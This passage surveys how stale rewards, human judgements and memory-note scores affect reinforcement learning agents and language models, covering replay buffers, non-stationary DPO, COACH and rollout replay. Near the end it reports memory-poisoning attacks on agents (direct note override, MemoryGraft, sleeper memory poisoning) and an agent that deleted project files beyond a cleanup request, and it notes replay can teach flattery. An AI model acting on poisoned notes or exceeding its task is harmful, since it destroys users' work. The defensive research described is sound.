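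The order in which the learner draws records can slow this down. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, agents drew a record more often if its forecast had a larger error, but they updated the measured error only when they added or drew the record. Suppose a robot has learned to forecast the reward for hiding dirt almost perfectly, and a new reward model then cuts that reward to 0. The forecasts for the records of hiding dirt now have large errors, but those records keep their low priority until the learner happens to draw them.

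The traffic agent may have had trouble with old forecasts too. For its first 20,000 steps, it learned more slowly than agents with fixed rewards. Zhao and colleagues suspect the changing reward model was responsible, but they did not test this. The slow learning could also have occurred because the early reward model was less accurate, since it had been trained on few comparisons.

### Experience that the agent never gathered

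If the sock robot has never picked up a sock, relabelling can teach it that pushing socks under the sofa is worthless, but its stored experience contains no example of what to do instead. Ibarz and colleagues' agents made no progress from comparisons alone in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games in which random play rarely finds any reward. Their buffers held too little useful experience, even though the rewards for everything in them were up to date.

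Human annotators tried to help by preferring clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a promising direction. This created what the researchers call "reward pits", in which the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour. It worked better to put demonstrations recorded by an expert player in the buffer and never discard them. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, significantly improved performance in the games where demonstrations helped. PEBBLE's exploration phase serves a similar purpose without an expert, though a robot rewarded for novelty may still miss what a task requires.

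The reward model also needs examples of new behaviour. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the task. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. Relabelling a buffer with that model would have updated the reward for every step, but the rewards would still have left out scoring.

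Stored experience can be useful even when it comes from another task, as long as the robot and its surroundings work the same way. Muslimani and Taylor trained a two-legged robot to walk using experience from one that had partly learned to stand. Similarly, they used walking experience to train a four-legged robot to run, and drawer-opening experience to train an arm to open doors. In all three cases, the robot did about as well as with data from the task itself.

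### Swapping the preference instead of the reward

Another technique, called relabelling, changes the task that a record belongs to. *Hindsight experience replay*, from 2017, does this for robots that are given goals. If a robot is supposed to put a cup on the table but puts it on a shelf, the learner adds a copy of the record with the shelf as the goal. The copy is a correct example of how to put a cup on a shelf. This works because the reward depends only on whether the outcome matches the goal in the record.

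Some researchers have extended the idea to agents with several objectives. The agent receives a separate reward for each objective and a set of weights, adding up to 1, that express how much the user cares about each one. It learns one policy that takes the weights as an input, so the user can change them later. Relabelling in hindsight replaces the weights the user requested with the trade-off the agent achieved.

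Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner earns 0.9 for speed and 0.1 for quietness on a step when its owner wanted both equally. Its total reward is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If the owner now cares more about quiet and changes the weights to 0.2 for speed and 0.8 for quietness, recomputing the total gives 0.26. Hindsight relabelling instead sets the weights to 0.9 and 0.1 to match what the robot did, which gives 0.82, although the owner never asked for those weights. Both methods leave the separate rewards for speed and quietness unchanged, but only recomputing makes the stored total reflect what the owner wants now.

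*On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Bonin, Strickland and Durand, 2026) tested hindsight relabelling with four algorithms in nine environments, mostly simulated robots that had to balance aims such as speed and energy use. Relabelling lowered performance in 19 of the 36 combinations, by as much as four standard deviations, and improved it in only one. The harm was greatest when relabelling replaced all the requested weights. In one hopping task, relabelling half of the steps made no difference, relabelling three quarters lowered performance by about half a standard deviation, and relabelling all of them lowered it by 3.5 standard deviations.

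Bonin and colleagues object that a trade-off, unlike a goal, is not something an agent reaches. A hopping robot that shuffles forward and falls over has achieved some balance of speed and energy use, but nobody would choose that shuffle as the best way to achieve that balance. An off-policy learner can cope with this, because 0.82 is the correct score for the vacuum cleaner's step under weights of 0.9 and 0.1, however the step came about. In 34 of the 36 combinations, the agents' forecasts also had smaller errors on relabelled records than on the originals, which suggests that incorrect targets did not cause the harm.

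The damage occurred because some weights dropped out of training, so the agents practised the few trade-offs they had achieved and got worse at the rest. In the harmed combinations, relabelled agents fell below 90% of the ordinary agents' performance for an average of 69% of the possible weights. Bonin and colleagues also tried a blend of three parts requested weights to one part achieved weights. The blend cut that average to 6% and restored performance in 16 of the 19 harmed combinations, but it made one unaffected combination worse.

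## Old human judgements in the training data of a reward model

Relabelling makes every stored reward match the newest reward model, but engineers fit that model to human judgements, some of which may be months old. If the robot's owner no longer agrees with them, relabelling applies an outdated preference to every step in the buffer. Engineers can't recompute a judgement as they can a reward, so they have to ask people again, which is expensive, or change how much each old judgement counts.

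### Preferences that change over time

Suppose the owner once compared two ways of vacuuming, one fast and loud and the other slow and quiet, and preferred the fast one all ten times. Two months later there is a baby in the house. The owner makes four more comparisons and prefers the quiet way every time. The Bradley-Terry formula then has one thing to fit, the probability p that the owner prefers fast vacuuming. The best fit is the share of judgements in its favour:

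p = 10 / (10 + 4) ≈ 71%

This gives fast vacuuming a lead in reward of ln(10/4), or about 0.92, so the robot goes on waking the baby. Now suppose a judgement loses half its weight every month. Each of the ten old ones counts as 0.25 of a judgement, and together they count as 2.5:

p = 2.5 / (2.5 + 4) ≈ 38%

The lead becomes −0.47 and the robot switches to quiet vacuuming. The result depends on how fast the weights shrink. If only one month had passed, the old judgements would count as 5, and the fitted probability that fast vacuuming is preferred would still be 56%. Discarding the old judgements would make that probability, p, equal to 0 on the basis of only four comparisons.

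In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) built this kind of discounting into non-stationary DPO, a training method for language models first released in 2024. Ordinary DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It measures an answer's reward by how much training has raised the probability that the model gives that answer. In non-stationary DPO, the Bradley-Terry formula uses a reward R(A, t) for each answer A that depends on the time t of the comparison.

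The method tries to learn the rewards at the present time T. It multiplies the training loss for each comparison by

d^(T − t − 1)

where d is a number between 0 and 1. The newest comparisons, from time T − 1, have a weight of 1, and setting d to 1 gives ordinary DPO. The method needs a date for every comparison, but it doesn't assume that preferences changed in any particular way.

Son and colleagues proved an upper limit on how far the trained policy can fall short of the best one, assuming a simple class of policies and comparisons from every period. The limit shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons, whereas standard methods for fixed rewards achieve n^(−1/2). Halving the limit takes 16 times as many comparisons, compared with 4 times for the standard methods. The limit also grows with the square root of the total change in preferences.

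In their main experiments, they trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 10,000 comparisons spread over 100 time steps. One reward model supplied the preferences before a change point and another afterwards. They measured how often the trained model ranked new pairs of answers the same way as the second reward model. When the two reward models disagreed about most of the pairs and the change came late, non-stationary DPO beat the ordinary method by up to 20 percentage points.

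If the change comes at step 81, only 20% of the comparisons have new labels, but with d at 0.95, the value used in this experiment, those comparisons have about 65% of the total weight. The new labels therefore outweigh the old ones even if the two reward models disagree about every pair.

The results were similar when preferences changed gradually. In one test, answers to survey questions about global issues shifted from those typical of the United States to those typical of Germany, Japan or Brazil. Non-stationary DPO ranked more than 60% of the test pairs correctly, against about 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding the time step to the prompt, so that the model could learn the change, made no meaningful difference.

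All of these changes in preference were simulated. In one set of experiments, Son and colleagues also calculated d from the date of the change, which an engineer with real data may not know. The value of d may not need to be exact, though, since accuracy in a small synthetic problem stayed above 80% for values from 0.5 to 0.97.

A changed preference is hard to tell from a careless answer. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Their analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session. On average, people changed their answers to the repeated comparisons 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

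The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's choices. The models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the people whose answers and apparent decision rules both varied most than for the steadiest group. In three of four tests, the models for the first group also became less accurate as more comparisons passed after training.

Some of the steadier people relied on fewer facts about the patients in later sessions. They may have worked out what mattered to them, and if so, their later answers are the better guide. But they may also have been tired, and then giving older answers less weight would favour the worse ones. Keswani and colleagues suggest reweighting for genuine changes of mind and noise-resistant training for random changes, but they found that the two often can't be told apart from choices alone.

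*Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) applies time weighting within a single conversation, where a later message can overrule an earlier one. It gives turns different weights in the training loss and also varies, by turn, how closely the trained model must stay to its starting version.

### Praise that depends on what the agent was doing

A judgement can go out of date even if the person's goals stay the same. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing any green ones. People rated each step from −50 to 50. In the first two rounds, some saw a bad dog that walked straight across the green squares, some an adequate dog that took a long detour, and some a good dog that took the shortest safe path. In the third round, every dog took the detour.

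The first step of that round was identical for everyone, but people who had seen the bad dog rated it 9.8 on average, while those who had seen the adequate dog rated it −18.3 and those who had seen the good dog rated it −10.8. People were judging the step against the dog's earlier behaviour.

MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback as the advantage of an action, which is its value minus the average value of what the current policy does:

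A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose leaving a sock under the sofa is worth 0, dropping it beside the basket is worth 0.5, and putting it in the basket is worth 1. While the robot still hides every sock under the sofa, dropping one beside the basket earns feedback of 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, its value minus that of the robot's usual action. Once the robot reliably puts socks in the basket, dropping one beside it earns 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Putting a sock in the basket now earns 1 − 1 = 0, meaning the trainer no longer praises it.

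Even when all of this feedback was sincere and correct when the trainer gave it, a learner that stores it as if it were reward can unlearn the skill. Suppose a robot's buffer holds ten early records of dropping socks beside the basket, each with praise of 0.5. It also holds 20 records of putting them in the basket, the first five with praise of 0.5 and the rest with 0. The average praise is 0.5 for dropping socks beside the basket and 0.125 for putting them in, so the robot goes back to the half-learned skill.

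MacGlashan and colleagues produced a similar failure on a wheeled robot trained with TAMER, an earlier method that treats feedback as samples of a fixed reward function. They taught the robot to stay still when it saw a ball, using many rapid rewards, and to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both objects, it correctly stayed still. They then gave it one more reward for staying, and it moved forward. The single reward was smaller than the total of the earlier rapid rewards, so it lowered the robot's estimate of the reward for staying.

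Their own method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses feedback f to adjust the policy directly:

change in θ = α · f · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, α is the learning rate, and the last term is the direction that makes the action more likely. Any praise, however faint, therefore strengthens an action. The robot learned five behaviours with COACH in under two minutes each, though one of the researchers trained it. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) later found that COACH can learn suboptimal behaviour when people give feedback in the form of rewards, correct actions or advantages. They proved that a modified version converges for all three.

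The original COACH has no replay buffer, so it uses feedback soon after the trainer gives it. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, added a buffer to train a neural network in the game Minecraft. Their version multiplies each replayed step's contribution by

π_now(a | s) / π_then(a | s)

If the robot used to drop socks beside the basket half the time and now does so 1% of the time, old praise for it counts a fiftieth as much. If it still does so 40% of the time, the praise counts 80% as much, even if the trainer would now scold the robot for it. The ratio can reduce the weight of old praise but cannot make it count as criticism.

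Two of the researchers trained the agents, which learned in 10 to 15 minutes from fewer than 100 pieces of feedback. Late in a task that required walking around the edge of a room, replayed updates sometimes made an agent cut across the middle. It usually recovered after a few more updates. Arumugam and colleagues attribute the lapses to neural networks' tendency to forget old skills as they learn. They did not test whether outdated praise contributed.

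Corrections such as "further to the right" raise the same difficulty. Some methods turn a correction into a target slightly to the right of what the robot did, and replaying it later pulls an improved robot back towards that target. *From Action Labels to Sets* (Li, Pérez-Dattari et al., 2025) instead stores each correction as a set of acceptable actions. Suppose a robot arm stops at 2 cm when it should reach 10 cm, and its teacher tells it to go further. A stored target of 3 cm would pull the arm back once it had learned to reach 9 cm, but the set "anywhere beyond 2 cm" would still contain the correct position. If the arm later overshoots to 12 cm and the teacher tells it to go back, the two corrections narrow the range to between 2 and 12 cm.

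Praise could similarly keep its meaning if the record included what the robot usually did at the time. For example, the judgement "beside the basket is better than under the sofa" remains true after the robot has learned to use the basket.

### Comparisons of behaviour that the agent has left behind

A judgement can also remain correct but provide little information about what the agent does now. Language-model developers often collect human comparisons of answers from a starting model, fit a reward model to those comparisons, and then train the language model to score well on it. As training goes on, the language model's answers become less like the ones people compared.

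Suppose people like longer summaries up to a point, but the reward model is so simple that it can only learn whether longer is better or worse. The language model mostly writes short summaries at first. Of 1,000 comparisons, 980 are between two short summaries, and people always prefer the longer one. The other 20 are between two long summaries, and people always prefer the shorter one. The best fit gives a 98% chance that people prefer the longer summary. Training then pushes the language model to write long summaries, and the reward model keeps rewarding extra length.

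Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that more comparisons from the starting model would not generally fix such an error. A reward model too simple to match human preferences everywhere fits them best where it has the most data. Their remedy is to refit it with a weight on each old comparison:

w = [π_now(A) · π_now(B)] / [π_start(A) · π_start(B)]

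This is the probability that the current model would produce both answers, divided by the probability that the starting model would. The method assumes that people's preference between two given answers has not changed, so it needs no new judgements.

If 90% of pairs from the current model in the example would be long, each comparison of long summaries gets a weight of 90/2 = 45, and each comparison of short ones gets 10/98, or about 0.1. The 20 long comparisons then count as 900 and the 980 short ones as 100. The fitted chance that people prefer the longer summary falls from 98% to 10%, which is right for most of what the model now writes.

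The correction relies heavily on those 20 judgements. A standard way to measure the information in weighted data is to divide the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. By that measure, the 1,000 comparisons now carry only as much information as about 25 equally weighted ones. Ackermann and colleagues proved that the reweighted fit approaches the best available reward model for the current policy as the data grow, but their upper bound on the fit's error is proportional to the largest weight.

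They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts and on chatbot requests. A large reward model was used instead of people to label the training comparisons and evaluate the results. The table shows how often the reward model rated the trained model's answer above a reference answer.

| Task and language model | Ordinary training | One refit | Two refits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
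| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

Only the first row averages several training runs. Two refits raised the total training time for the smallest model from 549 to 653 minutes.

Much of the improvement probably came from a change to the training penalty rather than from the weights. Ordinary training penalises a language model for moving away from the starting model. At each refit, Ackermann and colleagues changed the penalty to measure distance from the latest model instead. In a separate run on the summaries, this change alone, with the original reward model, raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. The full method with two refits reached 71.7%.

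The weights in these experiments were also nearly equal. To stop a few comparisons from dominating, the researchers raised each weight to the power 0.001, so a pair that had become a million times less likely kept 98.6% of its normal weight. A toy problem with two-dimensional actions supports reweighting more clearly because it used the full weights. Ordinary training stalled on this problem, while reweighted training came close to the best policy.

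Collecting comparisons of the agent's new behaviour, as Christiano and colleagues did, is the more direct solution. However, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that repeatedly refitting the reward model still changes the policy's objective. Ackermann and colleagues reset the value function at every refit to remove predictions based on the old rewards. The new value function was inaccurate at first, which may explain why refitting every 10,000 samples worked much worse than refitting every 100,000.

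### The cost of discounting judgements that were right

Suppose the owner's taste in vacuuming never changed, and the owner picks the way they prefer 70% of the time. A reward model fitted to all fourteen comparisons would give the less preferred way a higher reward about 6% of the time, counting a tie as half an error. A model fitted to only the latest four would do so about 22% of the time.

Experiments with stored corrections suggest that discarding old feedback can greatly reduce how much an agent learns. In *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks* (2018), a simulated teacher trained agents with and without a replay buffer of past corrections. Agents with the buffer learned more when 20% of their corrections were wrong than agents without it learned from error-free corrections.

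Son and colleagues found no such loss. When preferences stayed the same, non-stationary DPO performed as well as ordinary DPO. But they had plenty of data, since even with d at 0.95, their 10,000 comparisons carried about as much information as 3,900 equally weighted ones. They also tested a sliding window, which drops old comparisons completely. In their synthetic problem, preferences were stable for the last third of the period, and a window of that length worked best. A much shorter window ended up about as accurate but took longer to train, while longer windows included conflicting judgements and did worse.

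Discounting by age also reduces the weight of old judgements regardless of their subject. Suppose that a year ago the owner marked down clips in which the robot dragged a lamp by its cable. The robot stopped doing it, so no newer clips show it. If judgements lose half their weight every month, this judgement now has 1/4,096 of the weight of a new one. Full weights based on the current policy would also reduce its weight, because the robot no longer drags lamps. Either method would discard the judgement because the robot had learned from it, and a refitted reward model might then give dragging lamps a high score again.

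Engineers could instead repeat a sample of the old questions and give less weight to the old answers only on subjects where the owner's answers have changed. The owner would probably still object to the lamp but no longer choose fast vacuuming. In each of Keswani and colleagues' sessions, 12 of the 60 comparisons were repeated questions, so a check on that scale would use a fifth of the owner's answers.

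## Language models that learn from stored experience

Suppose a shop's support assistant keeps a record from March, when it offered a customer a refund and got a high grade. By June the shop has retrained the assistant, which now rarely gives such answers, so the record reflects the assistant's old policy. If the shop has also stopped giving refunds for that product, the grade is outdated too. The assistant may also have written itself a tip, "offer a refund early", with a score for how much the tip has helped. If the score comes from a month of faulty deliveries, it no longer accurately measures how useful the tip is.

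Any of these can go out of date while the others stay correct. A program that grades a maths answer by comparing it with the known solution will always give that answer the same grade. If a language model trains on old answers graded this way and something goes wrong, the cause must be that the policy has changed since those answers were written.

### A training run replayed from its own records

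Developers often train language models on-policy. The model writes a batch of answers, a checker grades them, and the developers update the model and throw the batch away. In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) kept the batches. In their main run, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, trained on maths problems for 1,000 steps. At each step it wrote 16 answers to each of 256 problems, and each answer earned 1 if it was correct and 0 if not. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of maths problems, rose from 57.4% to 70.8% over the run.

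The researchers then trained the original model again on the saved answers, using the same update rule, rewards and order. Accuracy rose at first, then fell to nearly zero by step 100. Every reward label was still correct, so relabelling would have changed nothing.

They also tried weighting each token (a word or part of a word) by how much more or less probable it had become since the original run, capping the weight at 2. This version kept up with the original run until about step 600, but then its performance dropped sharply and only partly recovered.

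A simpler procedure worked much better. The researchers ignored the rewards and trained the model to make all the saved answers more probable, whether right or wrong. With one update per batch, in the original order, this "maximum likelihood replay" stayed close to the original run throughout. On four benchmarks, the average gap ranged from 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. One benchmark was a set of logic puzzles on which the original run had raised accuracy from 2.1% to 69.7%.

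Imitating wrong answers did no harm because each batch came from a slightly better model than the one before. A model that copies a whole batch, including the mistakes, becomes about as accurate as the model that wrote it.

### Why correct rewards were not enough

The original update rule compares each answer's reward r with a baseline p, the model's success rate on that problem. In its plainest form, the average update is

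E[ (r − p) · ∇ log π(answer) ]

where the last factor is the direction that makes the answer more probable. When a model trains on its own fresh answers, subtracting p leaves the average update unchanged, because its effects on different answers cancel out. When another model wrote the answers, they no longer cancel. Sheng and colleagues show that the replayed update then pushes the model to increase

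p · [ KL(original ‖ replayed) − KL(original's correct answers ‖ replayed) ]

KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. The first term pushes the replayed model away from the original, so even a tiny difference caused by rounding can grow from one update to the next. The second term pulls the replayed model towards the original's correct answers. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a smaller model, the KL divergence grew by several orders of magnitude as accuracy collapsed.

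A simplified model with a separate adjustable score for each answer shows how the push becomes too strong. Suppose the original model solved a problem half the time and gave one wrong answer 10% of the time. After training on replayed answers, the model still solves the problem half the time but gives that wrong answer only 1% of the time. Training on fresh answers would lower the wrong answer's score by an amount proportional to 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. The wrong answer still makes up 10% of the saved batch, so replay lowers its score in proportion to 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05, ten times as much. Replay keeps pushing the score down this strongly however rare the answer becomes.

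In this simplified model, the excess would only make the wrong answer disappear sooner. But a real language model uses the same parameters for all its answers, and a wrong solution may share most of its steps with a right one, so such a strong push probably damages good answers too. Another of Sheng and colleagues' results fits this explanation. They used the original rewards to replay the training of an image classifier, which answers with a single label from a fixed list. Its final accuracy was within 0.6 percentage points of the original run's.

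Maximum likelihood replay is stable because it reduces KL(original ‖ replayed), the same quantity that the baseline increases. If the replayed model drifts from the original, training on the next batch moves it back.

A weakness of imitation is that the model comes to resemble whichever version produced the records it saw last. When the researchers replayed the batches in reverse order, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 57% to 70% in the first 100 updates, then fell back to 57% as the model reached the earliest batches. When they replayed the batches in random order, accuracy levelled off below that of the original run.

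The early records were also largely unnecessary. Training the original model repeatedly on the last batch alone, 0.1% of all the answers, brought it within one percentage point of the final model on three benchmarks. The smaller model needed more data. On a set of school maths problems, its gap was 5.2 points with the last batch and 0.9 with the last 50 batches.

### Limits on the age of stored answers

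Developers want to reuse answers because generating them takes a lot of time and computing. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that learns to answer questions by searching. With 128 questions, eight attempts at each and up to five searches per attempt, one training step can take more than 5,000 searches. Generating the attempts often takes over 70% of the training time. *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* reports that a well-designed replay buffer can greatly reduce the computing needed to generate answers without making the final model worse.

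Ma and colleagues start from prioritised replay, which draws a record more often if it seems to have more to teach. In the standard version, an answer's priority can stay high long after the model has changed so much that the answer is no longer useful. They multiply the priority by

exp(−age / τ)

where age is the number of training steps since the model wrote the answer, and τ sets how fast the priority fades. If τ is 100, the priority halves about every 69 steps. An old answer that started with ten times the priority of a fresh one falls below it after about 230 steps.

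They derive this formula from the amount of information in old data. Suppose a learner weights each of n old answers by the ratio ρ of its probability now to its probability when the model wrote it. Together they are worth about

n / (1 + Var(ρ)) ≤ n · exp(−KL)

fresh answers, where Var(ρ) is the variance of the ratios and KL is the divergence between the current and old policies. If the divergence grows by the same amount at every step, the upper limit shrinks exponentially with age. Ma and colleagues call that last assumption a heuristic. A model that drifts steadily in one direction would probably diverge slowly at first and then faster.

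Non-stationary DPO discounts old comparisons in the same way, but does so because people's preferences may have changed. Here the grades remain correct and only the policy changes, so the best discount rate for one purpose may be wrong for the other.

The researchers tested their method on eight tasks with models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Compared with on-policy training, the method raised scores by 46% on a search task and 367% on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. These are relative gains, which can look large when the starting score is low. Prioritised replay without the age discount consistently worsened performance.

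The method in *DyJR* (2026) sets a strict age limit, keeping only correct answers and discarding them after eight steps. It adds a small penalty if the model's probabilities for these answers move far from what they were when it wrote them, rather than rewarding the model for the answers again. The penalty discourages the model from settling on a single way to solve each problem. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 34.1% on six maths benchmarks when trained this way and 29.8% when trained with GRPO, a common on-policy method that compares each answer's reward with the average for the same question.

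Keeping answers for longer removed most of this gain. The average fell to 32.9% with a limit of 16 steps, 31.7% with 32 and 30.9% with 64. But when the buffer accepted answers only from problems that the model had solved in all eight attempts, raising the limit from 8 to 32 steps improved the average from 30.4% to 31.3%, because so few answers qualified that keeping older ones helped. Most of these figures come from single training runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

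*Off-Policy Value-Based Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents ReVal, a learning method better suited to old data. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and ReVal treats these scores as a Q-function. Its buffer holds 5,120 answers, and in each round 1,024 new answers replace the oldest, so an answer stays for five rounds. The learner uses each answer about twice. On seven benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 45.6% with ReVal, compared with 43.4% with GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 39.6%, compared with 38.4%.

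Even with a fixed checker, part of the training signal in ReVal can become outdated. The learner's target depends on the checker's result and on how probable the answer is under a reference model, which keeps the trained model from changing too fast. Performance stopped improving after about 200 steps when the reference model was never updated, so Wang and colleagues periodically replaced it with the current model. Each replacement changes the target for every stored answer. The learner can recompute the targets with the new reference model, but if engineers saved the old model's probabilities to avoid recomputing them, the buffer would contain stale labels for up to five rounds.

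For the larger model, they also subtracted the average reward of the eight answers to the same question from each answer's reward. A correct answer gets 1 − 1/8 = 0.875 if the model solved the problem once in eight attempts, but it would get only 0.125 if the model now solves the problem seven times in eight. The stored number becomes outdated as the model improves, just as people's praise for the virtual dog depended on how well it had behaved before. A buffer that replaces everything within five rounds leaves little time for the success rate to change.

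### From a checker to a learned judge

No program can reliably check whether a support assistant's reply is helpful and polite, so developers may use a reward model or another language model as the judge and improve it during training. Stored replies can then come from an outdated policy and also have outdated grades. Weighting them by probability ratios corrects only for the change in policy, not for the outdated grades.

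Relabelling would correct the old grades, but in a buffer the size of ReVal's, a judge that changed every round would have to grade all 5,120 answers each round instead of only the 1,024 new ones. Developers could also wait five rounds for the buffer to discard the last of the old grades. A short age limit chosen because the policy changes therefore also limits the harm from a changing judge.

Relabelling stored answers is not enough if the old judge also decided which ones to store. A buffer that keeps only successful answers lacks any that the old judge wrongly rejected. Old grades can also remain in the priorities used to choose which stored answers to learn from. One version of Ma and colleagues' method sets an answer's priority by the size of the reward it received when the model wrote it. Unless engineers reset the priorities too, the learner will keep drawing the answers to which the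 old judge gave the largest rewards.

Maximum likelihood replay has no reward labels to correct, but it can still teach a model the old values after developers change them. If the old judge rewarded flattery, the saved answers contain flattery, and a model that imitates them will learn to flatter. Sheng and colleagues' student model matched the original without seeing any rewards, so saved answers can preserve much of what the old rewards taught. To reuse such an archive, developers would have to remove or rewrite the answers that the new judge scores poorly.

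### Scores on written memories

Many agents built on language models learn from experience without changing the model. After a task, the agent writes a note about what worked or failed. When a similar task comes up, software adds the note to the model's prompt. An agent with thousands of notes needs a way to choose among them, and similarity to the task is a poor guide to whether a note will help.

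Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Synergy*, describe an agent that scores its notes from later conversation. A separate reward agent reads the messages that follow an action and infers how well it went. It gives a reward of −1, 0 or 1 for the outcome, for how well the agent understood the request, and for the quality of its execution, coordination and expression. It also gives its confidence c in these judgements, from 0 to 1. Each note has a value Q for each of the five aspects, and whenever the agent reuses the note, its values change by

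Q ← (1 − αc) · Q + αc · r

where α is the learning rate and r the new reward. The software favours notes that are similar to the current task and have high values, with a bonus for notes it has rarely tried.

Suppose the tip "offer a refund early" has a value of 1 when the shop stops giving refunds. If α is 0.25 and the reward agent gives −1 with a confidence of 0.8 each time the agent uses the tip, the value falls to 0.6, 0.28, 0.02 and then −0.18. The agent has to give bad advice four times before the value turns negative. If no one asks about refunds for a year, the value stays at 1. Replacing the reward agent would also leave each stored value unchanged until the agent reused that note.

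The tip's value may never fall if the reward agent sees only the conversation, because customers will still be pleased to get refunds regardless of the shop's new policy.

In tests on 500 software tasks, accumulated notes raised one model's success rate from 63.0% to 82.6% and another's from 60.8% to 83.0%. The agents went through the same tasks 15 and 12 times, so some of the improvement may come from notes about those particular tasks. In another test, a new agent received notes from earlier runs on the same benchmark, and its average score rose from 20.6 to 48.4.

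A note can also get a high value because the agent happened to use it on easy tasks. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ExpHarness*, address this by running each training task with and without the retrieved notes. The reward for the notes is

(score with notes − score without) + η · score with notes

where η sets how much the agent's overall performance counts. The second term brings back some of the problem. If η is 0.5 and the agent succeeds either way, notes that made no difference still earn 0.5.

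Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SpatialCraft*, use a randomised experiment instead. Their agent answers questions about images with tools that measure distances and identify objects. It attempts each training task several times, and each note is available in a random half of the attempts. If the agent succeeds in three of four attempts with a note and one of four without it, the note's contrast for that task is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The note's score is

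(sum of its contrasts) / (λ + number of tasks compared)

where λ keeps scores based on only a few tasks close to zero. After a minimum number of tasks, the agent deletes notes whose scores are zero or negative. With this method, the agent had the highest accuracy in all 20 combinations of four models and five benchmarks.

The agent may also rewrite a note, and the old score may not fit the new text. Liu and colleagues' system keeps a rewritten note's record if its score was positive and otherwise resets the record to zero. When two notes are merged, the system adds their records. The reset gives a corrected note a fair chance, but past success still protects a good note that a rewrite has made worse.

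Suppose a note's contrasts add up to 3 over ten tasks, and an edit then turns it into bad advice that lowers the success rate by 20 percentage points. The total doesn't reach zero until the agent has compared the new version on 15 more tasks. If the edit had reset the total to zero, it would be negative after the first of those tasks. Resetting every edited note would avoid this delay, but the agent would lose useful evidence whenever an edit only clarified the wording.

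### Corrupted notes

A note may also contain false or malicious advice. *ExpGuard* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that turned an unverified claim, that routine cleanup means clearing an entire workspace, into a note. When a user later asked it to delete only temporary files, it also deleted project files.

Chen and colleagues predict the risk of such a note for the task at hand rather than giving it one overall score, because its advice is harmless when the user does want everything deleted. To get training data, they run a task twice from the same starting point, once with the original note and once with a version whose instructions they have neutralised. They label the note an attack risk for that task if an attack succeeds only with the original, and a risk of task failure if the agent completes the task only with the neutralised version.

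A neural network learns to predict both risks from the note's text, its origin and the current task. When the agent retrieves a note that looks too risky, a language model rewrites it and the network assesses the new version. If several rewrites fail to make the note safe enough, the agent doesn't see it. A rewritten note doesn't keep a good score from an earlier version, as an edited note can in Liu and colleagues' system.

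The network caught 69% to 76% of risky notes across three benchmarks and three models, at a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. The researchers also tested the full system against three attacks, each on three further benchmarks. The table averages the results over the benchmarks and includes A-MemGuard, an earlier defence for agents' memories.

| Attack | Measure | No defence | A-MemGuard | ExpGuard |
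|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct override of notes | Attack succeeded | 53.6% | 22.2% | 13.1% |
| | Task completed | 34.1% | 58.1% | 67.8% |
| MemoryGraft | Attack succeeded | 58.1% | 15.5% | 12.7% |
| | Task completed | 31.3% | 63.7% | 67.4% |
| Sleeper memory poisoning | Attack succeeded | 60.6% | 22.2% | 19.5% |
| | Task completed | 29.1% | 57.0% | 61.6% |

The agent that deleted the project files was wrong about what cleanup meant. Its goals may not have changed, so this is better described as an error than as a conflict of values. ExpGuard also learns what counts as harm from fixed definitions of attack success and task completion. If the shop changed its refund policy, someone would have to update those definitions and run the paired tests again.

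### When memory weakens trained values

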